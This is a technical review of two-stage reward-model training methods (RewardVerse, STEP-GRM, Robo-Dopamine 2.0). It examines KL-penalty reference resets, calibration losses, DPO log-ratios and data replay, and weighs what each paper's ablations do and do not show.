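Interconnects' newsletter article *Recent reasoning research* recommends large batches that mix trivial, moderately challenging and nearly impossible questions as more promising than saving the hard ones for later. Because the model sees each question several times, it can learn from the harder ones when it is ready, and replaying easy examples may keep it from forgetting them. For reward models, a random sample from the pool would provide much of that mixture, with fewer wrong labels than a set of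 the model's apparent errors.

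## RewardVerse: a frozen first-stage checkpoint and a stronger penalty

Tang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) trained both stages of *RewardVerse*, a reward model for generated video, on the same 480 preference pairs, rather than selecting harder or more informative examples for the second stage. They instead changed what the model learned from those pairs. The second stage started from the first-stage model, used a frozen copy of it as the reference, and tripled one of the KL penalties.

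DeepSeek-GRM's cold-start model served the same two purposes, but its first stage was supervised fine-tuning without a reference. RewardVerse uses reinforcement learning with a reference in both stages, so its second stage had to either keep the first stage's reference or replace it.

### Criteria first, scores second

The team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent, began with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for text, images and video. When they prompted it to score videos directly from 1 to 5, its scores averaged 4.75, about 1.1 points above the human ratings. It gave the two videos different scores in only 58 of 240 pairs, and a video generator can learn little from a reward that hardly varies.

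RewardVerse splits the judging between two roles, both played by the same model with different prompts. The rubric writer reads the video's text prompt and the quality to be judged, such as lighting. It writes five criteria, each with a weight and tips on what to look for. It never sees the video, so it can't adjust the criteria to suit the video. The scorer then watches the video and rates it on each criterion.

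A program computes each rating as the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the scorer assigns to each digit. If 4 has a probability of 0.7 and 5 has 0.3, the rating is 4.3. The final score is the average of the five ratings, weighted by the importance of each criterion. Like a scalar reward model, RewardVerse returns a single number, but that number comes from probabilities over text, so a KL penalty can apply.

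### Two stages on the same 480 pairs

The training set has 30 video pairs for each of 16 qualities, from character design to the rhythm of cuts. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro used these pairs to write "seed rubrics". For each pair, it proposed criteria that would explain the human preference, scored both videos with them, and revised the criteria if the scores didn't match the human judgment. The team kept five rubrics for each quality.

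Stage 1 trains only the scorer, using the fixed seed rubrics. GRPO rewards it for scoring the preferred video above the other, and the reward keeps rising as the gap widens. To stop the scorer from exaggerating, the team added a calibration loss based on the gap between the human scores:

calibration loss = |model's gap − human gap| / 4

Suppose people scored two videos 4.5 and 3.0, and the model scores them 4.4 and 4.2. The order is right, but the gap is 0.2 instead of 1.5, so the loss is 0.325.

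Stage 2 also trains the rubric writer, which writes eight rubrics for each pair. The scorer applies each rubric to both videos, and GRPO reinforces the rubrics that best separate the preferred video from the other. The reward also depends on a rubric's format and on how similar its themes are to those of the seed rubric. The scorer now learns only from the calibration loss, because it could otherwise raise the reward simply by widening the score gap in every pair.

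Tang and colleagues train the scorer first because poor early rubrics would disrupt its learning. Stage 1 is therefore a cold start in the usual sense, but Stage 2 adds no new pairs. Each stage was set to run for one pass over the data, or about 60 updates. The seed rubrics come from the same pairs, so the scorer trains on examples whose criteria Gemini has already adjusted to give the right answer.

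### A penalty that triples

The table shows the main settings for each stage.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Stage 1 model |
| Frozen reference | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Stage 1 model |
| Role trained with GRPO | Scorer | Rubric writer |
| GRPO's KL coefficient | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score-side KL coefficient | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Calibration weight | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

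The score-side penalty is meant to stop the scale of the scores from drifting. The paper gives no formula for it, but it presumably compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference assign to the digits. The penalty's coefficient triples while the calibration weight rises by half, so the penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the loss that trains the scorer.

The scorer isn't necessarily under a stronger penalty overall in Stage 2. GRPO's own penalty, with its much larger coefficient of 0.1, also applied to the scorer's output in Stage 1, but it applies to the rubrics in Stage 2. The scorer may need less restraint by then, since GRPO no longer rewards it for widening gaps.

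The scorer still needs some protection because it shares weights with the rubric writer, so training the rubric writer can change the scores. The calibration loss can correct such changes, but RewardVerse leaves it off for the first 20 updates of Stage 2 and brings it to full strength only at update 30. RewardVerse uses the model from update 45, which did best on a validation set.

Replacing the reference keeps the penalty from undoing Stage 1. Suppose the original model gives the digits 5, 4 and 3 probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 for a video, so its score, the weighted average, is 4.7. Stage 1 changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, which lowers the score to 3.9. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.73. If the original model were still the reference in Stage 2, the penalty would pull the score back towards 4.7. With the Stage 1 model as the reference, the penalty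 starts at zero and discourages only changes made in Stage 2.

With a coefficient of 0.015, that pull would be weak. The penalty in this example would be 0.011, about the same as the calibration loss for a gap that is off by 0.15 points, assuming both terms enter the objective directly.

### What removing a stage shows

The team measured the Pearson correlation between the model's scores and human ratings on 994 test samples that were not in the training data, and averaged the results over the 16 qualities.

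| Training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Both stages | 0.530 |
| Both stages, criteria without tips | 0.497 |
| Without Stage 1 | 0.431 |
| Without Stage 2 | 0.456 |
| Direct training without rubrics | 0.439 |
| No training and no rubrics | 0.361 |

Either stage alone does about as well as direct training without rubrics. With about 62 test samples per quality, the average correlation has a sampling error of roughly 0.02, so the order of those three results means little. The advantage of using both stages is too large to attribute to the choice of test samples, although RewardVerse reports only one result for each set-up.

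Rubrics didn't help before training, either. The untrained model's average correlation over the same 16 qualities was 0.361 without rubrics, 0.341 with rubrics it wrote itself, and 0.312 with the seed rubrics.

The ablation doesn't show that the order of the stages matters. The full model had received about 105 updates when the team selected it, while a single stage provides only about 60. The paper describes no run that equalizes the total number of updates. Direct training used the same number of pairs, but the paper doesn't say that it used the same number of updates.

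Removing Stage 1 also removes most of the scorer's training. If the team left the rest of the schedule unchanged, the scorer in that run learned nothing from the calibration loss until update 20. A fairer comparison would train both roles together from the first update, for as long as the full model was trained.

The ablation can't show whether the new reference or the larger KL coefficient helped, because no run changes either one alone. Testing the reference would require starting Stage 2 from the same Stage 1 model but keeping Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the reference. Testing the coefficient would require repeating Stage 2 with the score-side penalty at 0.005 or zero.

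The full two-stage model corrected much of the original problem. When both versions wrote their own rubrics, training reduced the average overestimate from 0.61 points to 0.16 and nearly tripled the spread of the scores.

Training a video generator, Wan 2.2, with RewardVerse as the reward also raised its image-quality score from 0.640 to 0.653 and its prompt-following score from 0.428 to 0.446. Training with an earlier reward model, VideoReward, raised image quality to 0.648 but lowered prompt-following to 0.392. The team didn't train a generator against the Stage 1 model, so these results don't show what Stage 2 contributed.

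### How resetting the reference changes the optimum

Replacing the reference between stages also affects how far the model can move in total. As in the analysis of DeepSeek-GRM, the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* the coefficient. If the first stage ends at its optimum and becomes the reference for the second, the two factors multiply:

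*π*₁ ∝ *π*₀ e^(*r*₁/*β*₁)

*π*₂ ∝ *π*₁ e^(*r*₂/*β*₂) ∝ *π*₀ e^(*r*₁/*β*₁ + *r*₂/*β*₂)

Here *π*₀ is the original model, *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the models after each stage, and ∝ means "proportional to".

If both stages use the same reward and coefficient, the exponent becomes 2*r*/*β*. The reset therefore halves the total penalty, giving the same optimum as a single stage with half the coefficient. Tripling the coefficient in the second stage partly offsets this by reducing the exponent to 4*r*/(3*β*), which is equivalent to a single stage with three-quarters of the original coefficient.

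Without a reset, the second stage's optimum is *π*₀ e^(*r*₂/*β*₂), which doesn't depend on the first reward. With enough training, the second stage would erase the effects of the first, which would serve only as a better starting point. After a reset, the first-stage reward remains part of the optimum.

These formulas show only the direction of the effect in RewardVerse, because its scorer learns from a calibration loss instead of a reward in Stage 2, and 45 updates are unlikely to reach an optimum.

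### When the reward is a log-ratio

Resetting the reference has a more drastic effect when the reward is itself a comparison with the reference, as in DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

*r*(*y*) = *β* ln[*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)] + *β* ln *Z*

*Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves a log-ratio, the implied score that Oh and colleagues used to choose pairs.

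Now suppose the first-stage model becomes the reference for the second stage. At the start, *π* and *π*₀ are identical, so for any pair of answers *a* and *b*:

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = *β* ln 1 − *β* ln 1 = 0

probability that *a* wins = 1/(1 + e⁰) = 0.5

Every pair starts at 0.5, even those the first stage had learned to rank correctly. The first-stage preferences remain only in the weights, as a tendency to write some answers rather than others.

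In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured how well a model's probabilities alone predict preferences. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using several KL coefficients. The table shows how often each measure ranked the better answer first on held-out pairs.

| KL coefficient | Log-ratio to the reference | Model's own probability |
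|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

With a coefficient of 0.1, the log-ratio ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly, while the model's own probabilities did no better than guessing. If a developer then replaced the reference with the trained model, the log-ratio's accuracy would fall back to 50%, and the probabilities would be no better.

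A smaller coefficient leaves more of the preference in the probabilities but makes training less stable. The Mistral model's best score on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.3, with a coefficient of 0.01. At 0.005, its score fell to 12.4, and a second model, Tulu 2, degenerated.

The developer can recover the first-stage scores by keeping a copy of the original model, because the log-ratios add up:

ln(*π*₂/*π*₀) = ln(*π*₂/*π*₁) + ln(*π*₁/*π*₀)

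Scoring answers against the original model therefore includes the changes from both stages. Scoring them against the first-stage model includes only the second.

The reset also affects which pairs the second stage learns from. The DPO gradient gives more weight to pairs that the current model ranks wrongly, but if every pair is at 0.5, they all get the same weight. A developer who wants to select the first-stage model's errors must therefore score the pairs against the old reference before replacing it.

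Resetting the reference doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which updating the reference improved DPO. They also found that a stronger reference can help if it is similar to the model being trained, and a first-stage checkpoint meets that condition. The loss from a reset matters mainly when the log-ratio will be used as a reward model. RewardVerse doesn't have this problem because it reads its scores from the digit probabilities, which stay the same when the reference changes.

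### STEP-GRM: boundary comparisons without a KL penalty

STEP-GRM is a generative reward model that has no KL penalty in its second stage. Like RewardVerse, it writes its own criteria, but it compares two text answers on each criterion before choosing the better one. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with about 109,000 preference pairs and used a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, to write assessments. They kept only the assessments whose verdicts matched the labels.

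The cold start fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 20,000 of these assessments. The fine-tuned model then judged each remaining pair eight times, and the team kept the pairs it judged correctly two to six times. They used 5,000 of these "boundary" comparisons for 500 GRPO updates, at a tenth of the cold start's learning rate.

The boundary rule excludes most comparisons that are too easy and many that are probably mislabeled. Of the three invented comparisons used earlier to test R1-Reward's rule, it would select the small print about 6% of the time, the six-fingered hand 74% and the mislabeled photo 19%. UnifiedReward-Think's rule would select the mislabeled photo 90% of the time.

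The second stage also supervises the reasoning. A separate model, trained on 10,000 examples and then frozen, judges the two answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the final verdict. STEP-GRM receives a higher reward when its judgments on each criterion match this model's. Another training signal compares how likely STEP-GRM is to write the same assessment with and without a good reference rubric, and reinforces the parts that the rubric supports.

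The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter version. The average covers RewardBench and RM-Bench. The other columns show how the final verdicts and the judgments on individual criteria compare with human feedback from HelpSteer3.

| Training | Benchmark average | Correct verdicts | Correct criterion judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 77.6 | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Second stage, rewarded for the verdict | 78.3 | 74.9% | 54.3% |
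| Full second stage | 79.7 | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the verdict added 0.7 points to the benchmark average, while the full second stage added 2.1. Two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on supervising the reasoning, which brought in more information from the larger model. The average fell from 79.7 to 78.6 without the reward for individual criteria, and to 78.9 without the reference rubrics.

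The judgments on individual criteria got worse when the team rewarded only the verdict, which matches what Lai and colleagues found. In theory, a KL penalty should limit such a change because it preserves the reference model's mix of equally rewarded assessments. Chen and colleagues improved the reasoning by rewarding it directly, but they didn't test a KL penalty. The penalty might have prevented the decline, though it wouldn't have raised accuracy on individual criteria above the cold start's 58.6%.

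The team also reports no run on 5,000 randomly chosen comparisons, so the contribution of the boundary rule is unknown. A policy trained on data labeled by the 8-billion-parameter version did better than policies trained with several other reward models. But they report no policy trained with the cold-start version, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the second stage either.

### Robo-Dopamine 2.0: replaying first-stage examples

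Another way to preserve what a model learned in the first stage is to keep training it on the same kind of data. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin et al., 2026) did this with a process reward model for robots. The model takes camera images from two moments in a task and predicts the robot's progress between them on a scale from −100 to 100.

The model predicts progress as a percentage of what remains. If a robot goes from 20% to 60% complete, it has covered half the remaining distance, so the correct score is 50. Going from 50% to 52% scores only 4. States in which the robot has failed, for example by grasping the wrong object, have negative values, so moving into one produces a large negative score.

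The first stage trains on 200,000 pairs with large changes, drawn from the top 40% of each type of comparison. The second stage uses another 200,000 examples, mostly pairs with small changes or none, but a quarter are pairs with large changes, as in the first stage. The size of the correct score determines the stage, so the first-stage model is not used to select the data.

The team measured how well the predicted progress matched the true order of events, using a rank correlation averaged over five sets of tests. They trained every version on 400,000 pairs.

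| Order of training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pairs as the 25% replay version, shuffled | 0.9858 |
| Large changes, then small, no replay | 0.9866 |
| Large changes, then small, 25% replay | 0.9872 |
| Large changes, then small, 60% replay | 0.9867 |

The shuffled version uses the same pairs and training budget as the 25% replay version, so the difference between them measures the effect of training order. The other designs lack this control. Training in two stages raised the correlation by 0.0014, about a tenth of the remaining distance to a perfect score, and did better in all five sets of tests.

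The gain is still very small, and the team trained each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs could account for it. They also chose 25% after trying several replay rates, and 30% gave almost exactly the same result. Showing the model earlier images from the task raised the average from 0.967 to 0.986, a gain more than 13 times as large.

Replay added only 0.0006 over the version without it. The clearest sign of forgetting is in the tests with failed attempts, where the correlation fell from 0.9945 after the first stage to 0.9937 after a second stage without replay. With replay, it stayed at 0.9945. On the other reported sets, the second stage improved the results with or without replay.

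A frozen reference preserves the first-stage model's behavior, including its mistakes, on whatever inputs the second stage uses. Replay trains on the first-stage labels again, so it can correct the model's mistakes, but it directly protects only the kinds of examples it includes. Replay also works for scalar reward models, unlike the usual KL penalty.

RewardVerse draws on the same 480 pairs in both stages, so its scorer sees the human score gaps again in Stage 2. This full replay may prevent much of the forgetting that the frozen reference is meant to prevent. A run without the score-side penalty would show how much protection the reference adds.

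Xu and colleagues also used their reward model to train robots on three simulated tasks. The robots succeeded in 86.8% of attempts, compared with 72.2% for a version trained without failure examples or earlier images. These comparisons didn't vary the order of training, so they can't show whether a difference of 0.0014 in correlation affects a robot's performance.
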